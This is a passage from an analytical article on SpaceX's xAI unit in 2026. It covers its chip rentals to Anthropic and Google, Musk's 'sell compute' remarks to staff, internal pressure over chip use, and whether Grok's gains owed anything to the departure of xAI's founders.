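At full capacity, the two customers would pay SpaceX roughly $4 billion a month, more than its whole AI segment earned in 2025. Either side can cancel the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice after the first fixed terms end in January and March 2027, so that income could stop before the agreements' end dates. Anthropic could leave if it found cheaper chips, or Musk could decide he wanted the chips back.

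Some reports exaggerated the rentals. *‘Sell compute because we can’t compete’* (Udinmwen, 2026) appeared under a summary saying that SpaceX made more than half its money by renting to Anthropic and Google. The newspaper had reported that the AI unit as a whole brought in more than half. *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) gave the filed figures for the third quarter, when AI revenue was $7.6 billion out of $14.6 billion, or 52%. AI revenue had risen 830%, which implies about $820 million a year earlier, when it came mainly from X. If X still earned about that much, the rentals were at most 47% of SpaceX's revenue. They could easily pass half in the following quarter, with Google paying and more of Anthropic's capacity in use.

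### What Musk told staff in November

On 23 November, the *New York Times* reported that Musk had told SpaceX's employees that the company was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in AI and that renting out its chips paid better than using them for its own products. The report cited three people familiar with the matter. The newspaper, which had also seen internal messages, reported that in August Musk had briefly renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". SpaceX did not comment.

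Musk sounds less resigned in his full remark, as Ehsan quoted it, than in the headlines. He said that what mattered was "revenue per GPU, not benchmarks", and that a company that can't pay for its chips either goes bankrupt or becomes a computer rental company. He then told staff to "move the needle on revenue". He seems to have presented renting out computers as a failure, and to have wanted his engineers to avoid it by earning enough from Grok. He may have exaggerated how far behind they were to frighten them into working harder, so his remark is weaker evidence about Grok than the October tests are.

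They are good evidence of continued pressure. Musk required some engineers to explain in the chat each week why they needed their chips. He warned that anyone who wasted chips while the company was behind could be fired, and called such waste a betrayal of the team.

The rentals had made this pressure easier to express in dollars. On Google's terms, one chip earns about $8,400 a month, so a training run that occupies 100,000 such chips for three months costs SpaceX about $2.5 billion in lost rent, excluding electricity. Even a small experiment now has a visible price, and people who have to justify their use of chips every week will probably choose experiments that look safe. That could slow improvement in xAI's models, though Musk would reply that it stops people from wasting expensive equipment.

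xAI also gave up some of its own projects. In September it shut down the companions, whose disappointing results the *Financial Times* had reported in February. It moved engineers from Digital Optimus, the agent project that Musk had combined with Macrohard, to Grok's core abilities. Udinmwen's article reported that Musk had sidelined Imagine as well. When he reorganised xAI in February, Imagine and Macrohard had been two of its four divisions.

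### How much was due to the new leaders?

All eleven founders had left xAI by the end of March, and by August Grok was level with OpenAI's best model. In the same period, Musk bought Cursor, used its data, brought in engineers from his other companies and trained much larger models. He could cite Grok's progress as proof that he was right to clear out xAI's leadership, but he could have made these other changes with Ba, Wu and Zhang still at the company.

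Some of the credit may belong to the founders who left. Musk first disclosed the foundation model behind Grok 4.5 in late May, about two months after Kroiss and Nordeen left. Kroiss had reportedly been leading pretraining until then, so he may have helped plan the model. Similarly, the new software might not produce results until 2027, in which case a test that stops in December 2026 would be unfair to Nicolls.

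A rough comparison with other laboratories suggests that xAI's rise and later slide were partly shared across the field, and may have had little to do with who was running the company. In early June, only two laboratories had a model that scored above 50 on the Intelligence Index. By mid-July six did, including xAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The replacement of xAI's founders with Starlink executives didn't affect Meta or Moonshot, yet both rose in the same few weeks. In October, Google and Moonshot were also well behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

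If xAI had kept its founders, it might have caught up sooner because its teams were stable and experienced, or it might have stayed nine points behind, as it was in March. Nobody can know which, so the events of 2026 can't show whether Musk's demands in February made Grok better or worse. They are even less useful for explaining Ba's resignation, since he could have left because of the pressure whether or not it later worked.

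The missed deadlines since the founders left offer some evidence about where the pressure came from. In February, some staff complained that xAI's leaders had promised Musk too much. If those leaders had been the main problem, xAI should have missed fewer promises after they left. Instead, Musk publicly made several that it didn't keep. In June he announced that xAI would produce a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year, but it kept up a monthly pace of releases only until September. His forecast for Grok 4.7 was too optimistic, and Grok 5 is at least eight months late. His managers may have given him some of these dates, as their predecessors reportedly did. But by then he had replaced nearly everyone who could have misled him in February, and he still expected more than xAI could deliver.
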